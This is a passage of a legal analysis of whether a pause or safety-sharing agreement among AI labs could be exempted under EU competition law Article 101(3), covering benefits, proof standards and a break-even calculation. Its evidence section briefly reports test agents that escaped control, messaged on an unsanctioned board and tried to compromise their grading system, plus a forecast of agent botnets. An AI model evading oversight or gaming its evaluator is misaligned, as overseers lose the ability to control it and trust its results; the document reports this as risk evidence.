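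Reduced catastrophic risk is similar to the tyre's extra safety, which also consists of accidents that don't happen, except that the danger comes from outside the product the customer bought. The European Commission seems willing to accept benefits of this kind. In 2023 it used a reduction in water contamination as an example of a benefit that companies might claim, although cleaner water isn't part of the goods customers buy. It had also suggested in 2004 that a rule against selling a dangerous product to certain users might not restrict competition at all, if safety or health made the rule objectively necessary.

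Premise 2 is harder to establish because the agreement now affects the customer only through what other people do. The causal chain is short for A, where a lab learns of a weakness and fixes it, and an attacker then fails to exploit it. The chain is slightly longer for B because someone has to act on the test results.

The causal link between C and a lower risk is incomplete, because C does not stop the developer from releasing the model that failed the test. The agreement would delay the next generation, which might be more dangerous, but the known danger would remain. The labs should add a ban on releasing the failed model until they have dealt with the dangerous capability. The link would then be about as direct as a pause can make it.

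D uses computing power as a rough proxy for danger, because a lab might develop a dangerous capability while staying under the cap. D could still lower the risk if danger tends to increase with scale, but the labs would be asking an authority to accept a general tendency. Under C, they could at least point to a particular capability in a particular model.

Even where this argument works, it covers only benefits to customers. A pandemic would also kill people who have never used a chatbot, and saving their lives would not count as part of the hospital's benefit.

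### A catastrophe that society avoids

The labs could instead claim the whole benefit, which is a lower risk of catastrophe for customers and everyone else. This is closest to the reason they would give for pausing. They could make this claim for all four samples, subject to the same doubts about premise 2, and the argument now depends mostly on premise 3.

There are two ways to defend that premise. The first is that a catastrophe is an economic loss. An engineered pandemic or an attack on payment systems would destroy production on a huge scale, so avoiding one is "economic progress" in a fairly literal sense. Economists also regard a market as inefficient if companies ignore the harm they do to outsiders, so it would be strange if reducing that harm could never be an efficiency gain. The second is that saving lives is valuable whatever its effect on output, and that EU law requires authorities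 to count it. The second defence covers more, but it depends on how a long dispute about the purpose of Article 101(3) is resolved.

The European Commission's 2004 guidelines offer little direct support for either. They mention a benefit to society as a whole, but describe it as the result of companies using fewer resources or making more valuable products. On that account, society benefits because customers benefit. The second condition raises the separate question of whether people who buy nothing from the labs can be the "consumers" who receive a fair share.

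### The objection that a pause produces nothing

A sceptical authority could reply that the condition is about improving production, while C and D are agreements not to produce. The European Commission says that efficiency gains generally come from companies combining their assets to do something they could not do as well alone, but labs that agree to stop training do not combine any assets. The reference to "technical progress" looks even less helpful to the labs, since a pause is meant to delay one kind of technical progress.

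Making less can sometimes be an improvement, so the objection goes too far if it rules this out. In *Synthetic Fibres* (1984), the Commission exempted an agreement in which the main European producers closed surplus capacity, because the remaining plants could run more efficiently. In *CECED*, it later exempted an agreement between washing machine makers to stop selling the least energy-efficient models. In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission also recognises that competitors may want to phase out products such as plastics or fossil fuels, and processes such as coal-fired steelmaking.

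In these examples, though, something better usually replaces what disappears. The improvement was factories running closer to capacity and more efficient washing machines, and the closures were a means to it. The 2023 guidelines draw a similar distinction. Agreements that limit the parties' output of the products concerned do not qualify as sustainability standards, so they need an individual assessment.

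This suggests that the labs would have to show what replaces the models they give up. For C, the replacement could be a set of safeguards that the labs develop during the pause, and a later model trained with them. That answer is reasonable only if the agreement requires the labs to do this work rather than just wait. D has no obvious replacement for the larger models it forbids. More efficient algorithms would be a poor substitute, because they could produce the capabilities that the cap was meant to hold back.

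The labs could also argue that a pause speeds up progress in the long run, because a disaster might lead governments to halt AI development for years. But the argument depends on predicting both an accident and the political reaction to it, and an authority would probably consider that too remote.

The objection is therefore serious for D and manageable for C. It hardly affects A and B, which produce reports and test results and leave every lab free to build.

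### The objection that the labs are the danger

The catastrophe would come from the labs' own models, so it may seem perverse to let the labs restrict competition and count avoiding that harm as their contribution to progress.

EU competition law does not appear to reflect this intuition. The European Commission treats a reduction in river contamination as a possible efficiency gain even when the factory making the reduction caused the contamination. It explains that production and consumption can harm others in ways that companies and their customers do not take into account. In its view, public policy should address these harms first, but agreements between companies may help with whatever regulation leaves unsolved. The labs' agreement reduces risk if they would otherwise have released riskier models.

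The objection is stronger where the labs can influence the counterfactual. A lab can make an agreement look more valuable by announcing a reckless plan it would never have carried out. An authority should therefore look at what the labs do when no agreement binds them. Anthropic's unilateral decision to delay pretraining suggests that at least one lab would have shown some restraint anyway, and that part of the delay could not count as a benefit of C.

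To rely on this argument, the labs would also have to state in writing that their normal business carries a risk of catastrophe. They have said as much in public, but saying it in a legal submission would help a claimant in a later lawsuit about an AI accident.

### Whether public-interest benefits count

The labs could more easily rely on the benefit to society if Article 101(3) required authorities to weigh the public interest. Christopher Townley, a competition lawyer, defended a version of this reading in *Article 81 EC and Public Policy* (2009). He argued that the EU's other goals are relevant to assessing agreements and that the Commission and the courts had often considered them.

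The textual basis is a group of provisions known as integration clauses. Article 11 TFEU requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies and activities, and Article 12 requires it to take consumer protection into account. Article 168 requires all EU policies and activities to ensure "a high level of human health protection". Enforcing competition law is an EU activity, so on this reading the Commission cannot ignore health when it applies the exemption. None of the clauses mentions AI or catastrophic risk, but the health clause covers much of that risk, since most of the catastrophes people fear from AI would kill or injure many people.

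Supporters can also point to decided cases, several of them about jobs:

- In *Metro* (1977), the Court considered a German electronics maker's distribution system, under which wholesalers agreed supply forecasts with the manufacturer. It said that such forecasts help to stabilise employment, and that this counts under the exemption because it improves the general conditions of production.
- In *Remia* (1985), about the sale of a Dutch sauce business, the Court repeated that employment can count. It nevertheless upheld the Commission's refusal to exempt a long ban on competition by the seller.
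- In *Synthetic Fibres*, the Commission noted that coordinated closures made it easier to retrain and redeploy workers.
- *Ford/Volkswagen* (1992) is the exemption challenged in *Matra Hachette*. The factory was to stand in Setúbal, Portugal, according to the Court of First Instance, and the Commission took into account the thousands of jobs that it would bring to a poorer region, while saying that they would not have been enough by themselves.

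Safety has also appeared in the cases, usually as a product feature. In 1988 the Commission exempted a joint project between Continental and Michelin to develop a tyre and wheel system that could keep running after a puncture. The Commission's later example may have come from this case.

These cases are weaker support than they first appear. The Court tied employment to the conditions of production, so it did not quite treat jobs as a public good that could offset lost competition. In *Ford/Volkswagen* the companies also showed ordinary technical benefits, and the reviewing court found that the decision did not depend on the jobs. Labs that relied on a public-interest benefit alone would be asking for more than any of these companies received.

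Other scholars would confine the exemption to economic efficiency. Okeoghene Odudu, in *The Boundaries of EC Competition Law* (2006), connected Article 101(3) with productive efficiency, roughly getting more or better output from the same resources. Edith Loozen, in *Strict Competition Enforcement and Welfare* (2019), argued that democratic legislators should pursue public interests such as sustainability, and that companies should not restrict competition to do so.

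The 2004 change of system strengthened the case against counting public-interest benefits such as safety. When only the Commission could grant exemptions, it could weigh jobs in Portugal against competition in the car market as a matter of policy. Now any national court may have to apply the conditions in a dispute between two companies, and judges are badly placed to weigh public health against the price of software. In *Hilti* (1991), a case about abuse of a dominant position, the court was similarly reluctant to leave safety to companies. A maker of nail guns said it had acted against rival nails because they were dangerous. The court replied that it was not the company's task to eliminate products it considered unsafe when public authorities existed for that purpose. Labs that pause their own training are in a better position because they are not driving anyone else's product off the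 market, but the court's remark could still be used against them.

The European Commission took a middle position in 2004, saying that other Treaty goals count "to the extent that they can be subsumed under the four conditions". A goal such as health cannot excuse an agreement that fails one of the conditions. It also doesn't disqualify an agreement that protects health through an objective benefit meeting all four.

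This dispute probably matters less for catastrophic risk than for many other public goals. The survival of village bookshops is hard to value in economic terms, and a strict efficiency test may leave it out, whereas mass death and the destruction of infrastructure are enormous losses on almost any economic account. A broad economic test would therefore include much of what Townley's approach would, though perhaps not the interests of people not yet born. Odudu's narrower test is harder to meet, because a pause doesn't help the labs get more from their resources.

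Loozen's objection applies even if the benefit is economic. C and D would let a handful of unelected companies decide how much risk the public should bear and how much progress it should give up to reduce that risk. This is a good reason to prefer legislation, but it doesn't show that a lower risk falls outside the first condition.

### The Commission's position since 2023

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors move some way towards the broader view without adopting it. They say the first condition covers efficiencies "understood in broad terms", which allows companies to rely on a wide range of sustainability benefits, such as less polluting production, better conditions of production and distribution, and more resilient infrastructure. However, they still describe these benefits as efficiencies, and state that an agreement does not escape the prohibition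 merely because it refers to a sustainability objective.

Labs might describe their agreement as a sustainability agreement. The Commission defines sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Its open-ended list of objectives includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, so an agreement that protects power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks has a reasonable claim to the label. Preventing a loss of control over AI fits the general definition, though it is quite different from recycling and animal welfare. The label should make little difference, because the same four conditions apply whatever the labs call their agreement.

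Based on the guidelines, the labs can reasonably argue that a lower risk of catastrophe counts as a benefit under Article 101(3), and this is probably the better view of the law. A court could still disagree, since Commission guidelines do not bind it. A and B should satisfy the Commission most easily, because they can rely on safer products and need not show that benefits to society count. C has a fair chance if the labs commit themselves to safety work during the pause and hold back the model that failed the test, but D is doubtful even at this stage.

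The European Commission is flexible about what kinds of benefit count, but it expects companies to be specific about them. Companies that claim their agreement reduces water contamination, for example, are expected to explain exactly how it does so and estimate by how much. They can measure contamination before and after the agreement, but labs that paused to prevent a catastrophe would need to estimate how likely it would have been without the pause.

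## Proving a benefit that is uncertain and unlikely

If the labs pause and no disaster follows, that alone does little to prove that the pause helped, because there would most likely have been no disaster without it either. No EU court or authority has ruled on a claim like this, but the rules for ordinary benefits determine much of what the labs would have to prove. A rough calculation suggests that a pause could be worth its cost even if it reduced the risk only slightly, but the labs would find it harder to prove that it reduced the risk at all.

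### The standard of proof

Companies must substantiate every element of a claimed benefit, from its cause to its timing. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004), companies that claim cost savings must estimate them as accurately as they reasonably can and explain their method. Those that claim other benefits, such as a better product, must explain in detail why these are objective economic benefits. The Commission accepts that valuing such benefits takes judgement, and it asks for estimates only as far as the circumstances reasonably allow.

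The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) are a little more flexible about benefits to society at large. If there are no data for a quantitative analysis, companies can offer other evidence, provided it shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to consumers in the relevant market. Reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations carry particular weight.

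The benefit in the Commission's example is much easier to prove than any the labs could claim, because it can be measured in utility bills and the labs have no equivalent measure. In the example, manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, so some buyers pay at least €40 to €70 more per machine. Studies show that the average buyer recovers the difference within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills.

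In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice required "convincing arguments and evidence", but these need not show that a benefit is certain. *GlaxoSmithKline* allows for future benefits that are sufficiently likely, and the Court there also approved of asking whether the agreement seems more likely than not to make appreciable advantages possible. On Chillin'Competition, Petit read this as a balance of probabilities, under which a 51% likelihood is enough.

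That reading is not settled. *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014) concerned a fee that a shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on each card payment. Lloyds Banking Group argued that the balance of probabilities was the correct test, and the Commission replied that no case law supported it. The Court of Justice did not decide the point, because Lloyds had not identified which part of the lower court's judgment was wrong. The labs should prepare for a court that requires a probability somewhat higher than 51%.

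*MasterCard* also makes it harder to prove the causal link. The Commission had accepted that card payment systems represent technical and economic progress, but the lower court held that this was irrelevant because the companies had to show a benefit from the fee itself. On appeal, the Court of Justice rejected Lloyds' argument that the benefits of the whole system should count (Competition Bulletin, 2014). Labs likewise could not count all the safety work they do during a pause as a benefit of the pause. Safeguards they could have built while they continued training would not count.

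The lower court added that a lack of suitable data does not ease or reverse the burden of proof. Agence Europe's *Judge endorses MasterCard ruling* reports that Paolo Mengozzi, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, also thought the Commission had not demanded too much evidence. Labs are therefore unlikely to get much sympathy if they argue that catastrophic risk is impossible to measure.

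Under *GlaxoSmithKline*, the facts a company presents can oblige its opponent to provide an explanation or justification. If the opponent provides none, a court may conclude that the company has proved its case. A claimant faced with detailed test results and an independent incident report could not simply dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe as far-fetched.

The Commission also considers efficiencies when it reviews mergers, and some large companies want a different standard there. *Contribution to the Review of the Merger Guidelines* (2026), by ERT, an association of European industrial leaders, proposes changes to both the legal criteria and the standard of proof. Any reform would apply to mergers, so the labs could cite it only by analogy when defending an agreement under Article 101.

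### Whether a lower risk is itself a likely benefit

An authority could doubt the value of a pause because it doubts that the catastrophe would ever have happened, or because it doubts that the pause makes the catastrophe any less likely. Reducing the risk of an unlikely catastrophe still makes people safer, just as a working smoke alarm does even though most houses never burn down. But a pause that doesn't reduce the risk is like a broken alarm, which makes no one safer however likely a fire is.

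Suppose a pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. If the benefit is defined as avoiding a catastrophe, the labs fail to prove it, because there is a 99.5% chance that the pause makes no difference to the outcome. If the benefit is defined as lowering the risk, the pause is certain to provide it.

The second description is better. Most drivers who buy the puncture-resistant tyre in the Commission's example will never need its protection, yet the Commission counts the extra safety as an objective benefit. Because manufacturers sell millions of tyres, the number of accidents almost certainly falls, whereas a catastrophe either happens once or doesn't happen. That difference matters to an insurer or a statistician, but much less to an individual customer. Someone whose chance of dying falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 is safer, whether or not many other people would have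 died at the same time.

Doubt about whether the pause works is more damaging to the case for exemption. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the pause lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 70% chance that it does nothing. On average it lowers the risk by 0.3 points, which may be worth a great deal. But the pause will probably achieve nothing, so it fails the test in *GlaxoSmithKline* as Petit reads it.

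A court would probably reject any argument by the labs that a 30% chance of lowering the risk is itself a reduction in risk. The argument is mathematically correct, but accepting it would let companies present any speculative benefit as a certain one by counting the chance itself as the benefit. The requirement that benefits be sufficiently likely would then no longer exclude anything.

The most defensible approach is to separate doubt about whether the agreement lowers the risk of a catastrophe from doubt about whether the catastrophe would occur. The labs would have to prove to the usual standard that their agreement lowers the risk appreciably. They would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely, though its probability would affect how large the benefit can be. No court has confirmed this approach, and a cautious court could require the catastrophe itself to be reasonably likely.

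### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Agreement C, the six-month pause, costs customers in the EU €10 billion, mainly because they wait longer for better models. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill 1% of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, or 4.5 million people. The Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport puts the average cost of a road death at about €3.3 million. Most of that figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying.

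The catastrophe would then cost:

4.5 million deaths × €3.3 million = €14.85 trillion

To break even, the pause would have to lower the probability of the catastrophe by:

€10 billion ÷ €14.85 trillion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

That is about 1 in 1,500. The pause costs about €22 per EU resident and reduces each resident's chance of dying by about 1 in 150,000. The calculation includes every resident's life, although the second condition may not allow the labs to count people who aren't their customers.

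The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Required reduction in probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 percentage points |
| The pause costs customers €50 billion | 0.34 |
| The catastrophe kills 0.1% of residents | 0.67 |
| The catastrophe kills 10% of residents | 0.007 |
| A life is valued at €1.5 million | 0.15 |
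| The catastrophe would come in 20 years, with a 3% annual discount | 0.12 |

Under the 2004 guidelines, a future gain is worth less than an equal gain today, so companies must discount it to allow for inflation and lost interest. The Commission uses a rate of 3% in its impact assessments. Customers bear the cost of a pause immediately, while the benefit comes when the catastrophe would have happened. Even over 20 years, discounting does not quite double the required reduction in risk. The death toll affects that figure far more and is much harder to estimate.

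The lower the probability of catastrophe without a pause, the larger the share of that risk the pause has to remove to justify its cost. If the probability is 1%, the pause has to remove about a fifteenth of the risk. If it is 0.1%, the pause has to remove about two thirds. Below roughly 0.07%, even a pause that removed all of the risk would cost more than it was worth.

For a smaller catastrophe, the pause would have to reduce the probability by much more. According to Il Foglio, Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions in damage. If the damage were €300 billion, all of it in the EU, the pause would have to lower the probability by more than three percentage points, about fifty times the reduction needed in the first example.

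### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The break-even figure helps a little, because the labs need only show that the reduction is probably larger than 0.07 points, rather than defend an exact estimate. But experts could reasonably disagree about whether a six-month pause would achieve that, and since the labs bear the burden of proof, an even split would count against them.

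Another problem is that a large enough potential loss can justify almost anything. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the EU, the pause breaks even once it lowers the probability by about 1 in 150,000. The same reasoning would support a permanent compute cap, or perhaps even a price cartel that spent a little of its profits on safety. This is a good reason not to grant the exemption on the break-even calculation alone. Nobody can distinguish a reduction of 1 in 150,000 from no reduction or a small increase, so the labs could not show that the reduction was more likely than not. The standard of proof therefore excludes the most extreme versions of the argument, as long as courts apply it to the agreement's effect on the risk.

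The calculation also leaves out the good that later models might do. If six months' delay held back medical advances that would have saved about 3,000 lives in the EU, the cost of the pause would double, and so would the required reduction. The labs could not fairly count everyone who might die in a catastrophe while ignoring patients who would have benefited from faster progress. The €10 billion figure may also be too low because labs that get used to a common pace might innovate less after the pause ends, given that the Commission regards competition as an important long-term source of innovation.

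The most serious problem for C is that it might only postpone the catastrophe. If the labs resume training after six months with the same methods and safeguards, they face the same danger half a year later. If the catastrophe were certain, delaying a loss of €14.85 trillion by six months would be worth about 1.5% of it at a 3% discount rate, or roughly €220 billion. A pause that costs €10 billion would therefore break even only if the catastrophe was at least 4.6% likely. The pause could even raise the risk if the labs rushed to make up for lost time.

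The labs would therefore do better to prove what they can achieve in six months than to argue about the exact size of the danger. For example, they could identify the weakness that made a model fail its test, explain why they need time to fix it, and describe how they will check that the fix works. This would also help them explain why the pause lasts six months.

### The evidence available in 2026

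The July attack on Hugging Face is probably the labs' best evidence that a serious risk exists. Il Foglio, which opposes a pacing agreement, accepts that the incident is well documented and lists accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Holland & Knight, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

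The incident shows that a lab can lose control of its own models during a test. It is much weaker evidence that a similar failure could kill millions of people. OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards it uses in its products. Il Foglio points out that Amodei's essay does not explain how he got from this incident to his forecast of a global botnet, and an authority would ask him to explain that.

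The incident also supports Agreement A more than Agreement B. Agreement A would have helped other labs learn quickly how the agents escaped. Agreement B would not have prevented the attack, because it requires tests only before release and this model had not been released. To use the incident to support Agreement B, the labs would have to extend it to models they use internally.

Safety evaluations provide more specific evidence. Holland & Knight give the example of a test that measures how often a model can exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. A high score shows that the model has a dangerous skill, but the labs would still have to show that someone is likely to misuse it or that the model might use it on its own, and that existing defences would fail. The labs would always have a recent test result to support Agreement C, but might not have one for Agreement D.

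The source of the evidence also matters. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on misuse of its models, and two days before Amodei's September essay it released one on attempts to develop biotechnology that could also be used to make weapons. Il Foglio cautions that this is the company's own data. An authority would probably be wary of it too, since the labs could profit from a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, whose findings would be more persuasive.

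Expert surveys suggest that the risk is far from negligible, but estimates vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans failed to control AI. The second outcome is included in the first and cannot be more likely, so a court should not treat these answers as precise measurements.

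A 2022 forecasting tournament produced a similar spread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was about 2% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 12% among AI specialists. Even the lower figure seems to help the labs, because C would break even if the probability of such a catastrophe fell by only 0.007 percentage points. But the estimate covers several decades, and a six-month pause might affect very little of that risk. Neither study included a question about how much a pause would help.

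The European Commission prefers reports by public authorities and academic organisations, so the labs could cite the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote with the support of some 30 governments. Its first full edition, from January 2025, described loss of control as a possible risk and noted wide disagreement among experts about its likelihood. The report would help the labs show that credible experts take the risk seriously, but it does not give a figure for its probability.

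The labs can probably prove that frontier models create some risk of catastrophe. They would struggle to prove that a six-month pause appreciably lowers that risk unless they could point to specific safety work that needed the time. A and B require less evidence, because they restrict competition only slightly, if at all.

New evidence could affect C and D differently. The exemption lasts only as long as an agreement meets the four conditions, so the labs would have to keep justifying D while the cap remained. But if an agreement's effects are irreversible, the Commission assesses it only on the facts at the time the companies carried it out. Its example is two companies that abandon separate research projects they cannot later revive. The labs could argue that a completed pause is similar, since customers cannot get the six months back. If an authority agreed, the pause would not become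 unlawful in retrospect if the dangerous test result later turned out to be a false alarm.

### Whether the precautionary principle helps

The precautionary principle allows EU authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, but the Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

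The court held that authorities can act before a risk is fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They also need a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. The labs would like the same standard to apply to a pause, since it would let them rely on a serious but unproven danger.

The precautionary principle probably does not help the labs directly, because it lets public authorities act under uncertainty but does not permit companies to restrict competition. The court also said that scientific expertise is not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority, which is why politicians could depart from the committee's advice. The labs have expertise but are not elected. They also still bear the burden of proof, with no exception for precaution.

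The labs might still benefit indirectly if the Commission assessed their agreement. As a public authority, the Commission must take health protection into account, and it could reasonably treat a well-supported but unproven risk as real. A national court hearing a damages claim has less reason to do so, because it must decide whether the companies have proved their case. *Pfizer* is also useful as a minimum standard, since a danger too hypothetical to justify a public ban is almost certainly too hypothetical to justify a private agreement.

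### What insurance pools suggest

Insurers have obtained exemptions for cooperation on rare and poorly understood risks. *Assurpol* (1992) concerned a pool that French insurers and reinsurers had formed to cover pollution damage. The Commission found that the pool restricted competition but exempted it. Insurers had little data on such damage and the losses could be very large, so pooling gave them more capacity to provide cover and helped them understand the risk. The Commission had reached a similar result in *TEKO*, which concerned a German pool that insured space risks, among others.

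These decisions support the idea that protection against an unlikely event is a benefit in itself. The insurers didn't have to prove that a pollution disaster would probably happen, and the Commission treated the lack of data as a reason to cooperate.

A pause is harder to justify than an insurance pool, though. A pool's policyholders are covered from the first day, and the premium is some indication of what that cover is worth. There is little doubt that a pool provides insurance, whereas the main doubt about a pause is whether it improves safety at all. A pause also makes customers wait, while a pool gives them something they might not otherwise be able to buy.

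The closest parallel is therefore Agreement A. Labs that share incident reports would learn about failures that each sees too rarely to understand alone, much as insurers learn by pooling claims data. From 2003 until 2017, EU regulations also exempted insurance pools for new risks during their first three years, whatever their market share, and applied market share limits after that. The labs could argue for similar flexibility while the evidence on AI risk is still thin, but that argument would weaken as they collected more test results and incident reports.

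## A fair share for consumers when the benefit falls on everyone

The break-even calculation for a six-month pause included the lives of all EU residents. The second condition of Article 101(3) requires a fair share of the benefit for "consumers", who are a smaller group because many residents do not use frontier models. A pause could therefore have a net benefit for Europe as a whole and still fail this condition.

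### Who the consumers are and what share is fair

The European Commission counts both direct and indirect users as consumers, including wholesalers, retailers and private individuals further down the chain. The French version of the Treaty uses *utilisateurs* (users) where the English has "consumers". If a company builds accounting software on a frontier model, both the company and the shops that buy the software are consumers, but citizens in general are not.

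The Commission considers a share fair if the benefits to these customers at least make up for the harm to them. The word "share" is slightly misleading, because the size of the total benefit doesn't matter. If a pause costs customers €10 billion, they need benefits worth at least €10 billion, whether everyone else gains nothing or €1 trillion.

The test applies to customers as a group. The European Court of Justice's *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006) concerned a Spanish register in which lenders shared information on how borrowers had repaid their debts. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, objected that some people would pay higher interest or be refused loans because of the register. The Court accepted that this could happen, but held that the test depends on the overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets, not the effect on each one. So if a start-up went bankrupt while waiting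 for a better model, that alone would not prevent an agreement to pause from being exempted.

The Court also said that the overall effect "must be favourable", while the Commission asks that it be at least neutral. A pause whose benefits exactly offset its harms would satisfy the Commission but perhaps not a court, so the labs should aim for benefits that clearly exceed the harms.

In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission considers indispensability before the fair share so that it can exclude the effects of unnecessary restrictions. If three months would have been enough for the safety work, the labs could not use the benefits of a six-month pause to justify the extra three months.

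Agreements A and B may not need a detailed calculation, because the European Commission accepts that none is necessary if the harm is clearly insignificant compared with the potential benefits to customers. Labs that shared incident reports could probably rely on this, but labs that stopped training could not.

### Benefits outside the relevant market

Authorities normally weigh harm and benefits within the same relevant market, which Competition Policy International (2014) describes as balancing "market by market". The EU courts have been less consistent, and the labs could cite one judgment in support of a much broader approach.

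In *Compagnie Générale Maritime* (2002), shipping lines that carried containers between Europe and the Far East had jointly fixed the price of inland transport. They argued that this kept sea transport prices stable. The Court of First Instance said that an assessment should include advantages on every other market where the agreement might have beneficial effects (paragraph 343 of the official report). It noted that the exemption covers technical or economic progress "without requiring a specific link with the relevant market". ETUCLEX's *Compagnie Générale Maritime and Others v. Commission of the European Communities*, an entry in a legal database of the European Trade Union Confederation, cites the passage as evidence that the courts chose a broader approach than a narrow consumer welfare standard.

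The passage is of limited help because the shipping lines lost, partly because they failed the fair share condition. The Commission had found that their agreement only kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been. The lines replied that they carried only 38% of the traffic and that enough competition remained. The court called this irrelevant because the lines were playing down the harm without showing that the agreement took account of users' interests. Labs would make the same mistake if they argued only that customers could keep using existing models during a pause. The court also allowed the Commission to draw conclusions from the large number of complaints by users, and the Californian lawsuit suggests that a pause would lead to complaints too.

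*MasterCard* (2014) is the more important authority because it is later and comes from the higher court. The restriction in that case harmed shops, while cardholders received much of the claimed benefit. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that benefits on a separate but connected market count, but cannot by themselves justify an agreement if customers on the restricted market gain nothing appreciable from it, particularly if the two groups of customers are not substantially the same. Shops therefore had to benefit too, though not necessarily as much as cardholders.

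The judgments are compatible if *Compagnie Générale Maritime* determines where a benefit may arise and *MasterCard* determines who must receive some of it. The labs could then cite the protection of people who have never used a model, including their lives, but would still have to show a benefit to their own customers.

It is less clear how large that benefit must be. The Court said in *MasterCard* that the combined advantages to shops and cardholders could have justified the fee if the shops had gained appreciably, even if their gain was too small to make up for the harm. Labs could argue by analogy that once their customers gain appreciably from a lower risk, the benefit to everyone else can make up any shortfall. The analogy is weak for people who buy nothing, because cardholders were customers of the same payment system as the shops and the Court relied on the interaction between the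 two groups. It is more promising for customers in neighbouring AI markets.

### The benefits that the Commission recognises

The sustainability chapter of the 2023 guidelines contains the Commission's most detailed account of what customers can gain from an agreement. It covers individual use value, individual non-use value and collective benefits, and paragraph 590 allows companies to rely on any combination of them. The chapter's reasoning would apply equally well to AI safety.

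Use value (paragraphs 571 to 574) is what customers get from the product itself. The European Commission mentions vegetables that taste better because farmers used organic fertiliser, and detergent that costs less because manufacturers agreed to sell it in smaller bottles. An AI agent that stays within its permissions also has use value. Labs could also argue that sharing the cost of testing would lower prices. But the Commission thinks savings in fixed costs are less likely to reach customers than savings in variable costs, and a safety test is a fixed cost because it costs the same however many people later use the model.

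Non-use value (paragraphs 575 to 581) comes from customers' concern for others. Some people buy a washing liquid because it pollutes the water less, even though it cleans no better. A subscriber might likewise prefer a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, although the refusal will never affect the subscriber's own use. The Commission treats this value as a kind of quality, and companies can measure it by finding out how much more customers would pay for it.

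Collective benefits (paragraphs 582 to 589) arise whether or not individual customers value them, and reach more people than the customers in the relevant market. The Commission recognises them because voluntary purchases do not solve every problem. A customer who switches to a more cautious lab bears the whole cost of using a weaker model and barely changes the risk of catastrophe, so even a customer who is worried about that risk has little reason to switch. This makes collective benefits the natural category for a pause. Under paragraph 587, the labs would have to:

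1. describe the benefits clearly and show that they have occurred or are likely to occur;
2. define who the beneficiaries are;
3. show that the customers in the relevant market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them;
4. show that the customers' part of the collective benefits, together with any use and non-use value, outweighs the harm to those customers.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*, this opens only a "narrow window". The Commission adds that a collective benefit will often require the participation of companies with a large part of the market. If only two of ten manufacturers stop selling their more polluting washing machines, customers can still buy such machines from the other eight, and a pause by two labs would have the same weakness.

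### Measuring what customers would pay

Suppose 200 million people in the EU use frontier models. A pause that costs them €10 billion would cost each of them €50 on average. To justify the pause by willingness to pay alone, the labs would need a survey showing that users would pay at least €50 for it on average. Some users could be unwilling to pay anything, because the Commission looks at the overall effect on customers rather than the effect on each one.

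The European Commission warns that people's survey answers may not match what they buy. It therefore wants surveys to provide context and to take account of social norms, consumers' knowledge and habits, and their expectations about what others will do. Those expectations are particularly relevant to AI. A law firm might refuse to wait for a better model if its rivals could buy one now, but accept the delay if its rivals had to wait too. A survey limited to the firm's own purchases would miss this.

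Sceptics could reply that customers reveal their preferences when they switch to the newest and most capable model. Switching is decent evidence of what they want from a product, but weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept collectively, since no single purchase has much effect on the risk.

Very small probabilities are a more serious difficulty. In *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about health risks and found that the amounts people said they would pay usually varied too little with the size of the risk reduction. Someone might offer €50 to lower a risk by 1 in 10,000 and nearly as much to lower it by 1 in 100,000. A survey could therefore show strong support for a pause without showing that the proposed pause was worth €50. The labs should test whether respondents offer appreciably more for a larger reduction, and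 should not rely on the survey if they don't.

The labs should also avoid double counting. If they survey consumers on what they would pay for a pause, the answers will include the value consumers place on their own safety, which the labs may already have claimed as a collective benefit. The labs should therefore ask separately what consumers would pay to protect others. The Commission tells companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers, which a lab whose staff think about catastrophic risk every day could easily do.

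### Whether AI users overlap with the people at risk

The European Commission illustrates the overlap test with fuel and cotton. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so this benefit can count. Shoppers who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton probably live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fertiliser. The benefit to those fields counts only to the extent that the shoppers would pay for it.

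A catastrophe that struck everyone would be closer to the fuel example. Every user is at risk, so users clearly "form part of" the beneficiaries, which is all the wording of paragraph 587 requires. However, a footnote to that paragraph states that a substantial overlap is less likely if the benefits are spread across a large section of society, and a lower risk of such a catastrophe would benefit everyone.

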